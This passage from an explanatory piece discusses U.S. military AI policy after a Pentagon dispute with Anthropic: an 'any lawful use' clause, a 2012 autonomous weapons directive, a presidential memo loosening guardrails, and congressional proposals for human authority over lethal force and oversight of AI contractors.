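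The officials were taking Anthropic's side, and the Pentagon's decision was about a supplier, so someone may have considered the uses elsewhere even though the decision doesn't discuss them. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. But an "any lawful use" clause requires no assessment beyond whether a use is legal, and the internal rules may be getting looser. In June, *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) reported that a presidential memorandum had ordered a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI.

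If elected representatives should decide, Congress is the obvious body to do it. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over the use of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). A separate bipartisan bill would set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December 2026, about two and a half years after the military began using Claude.
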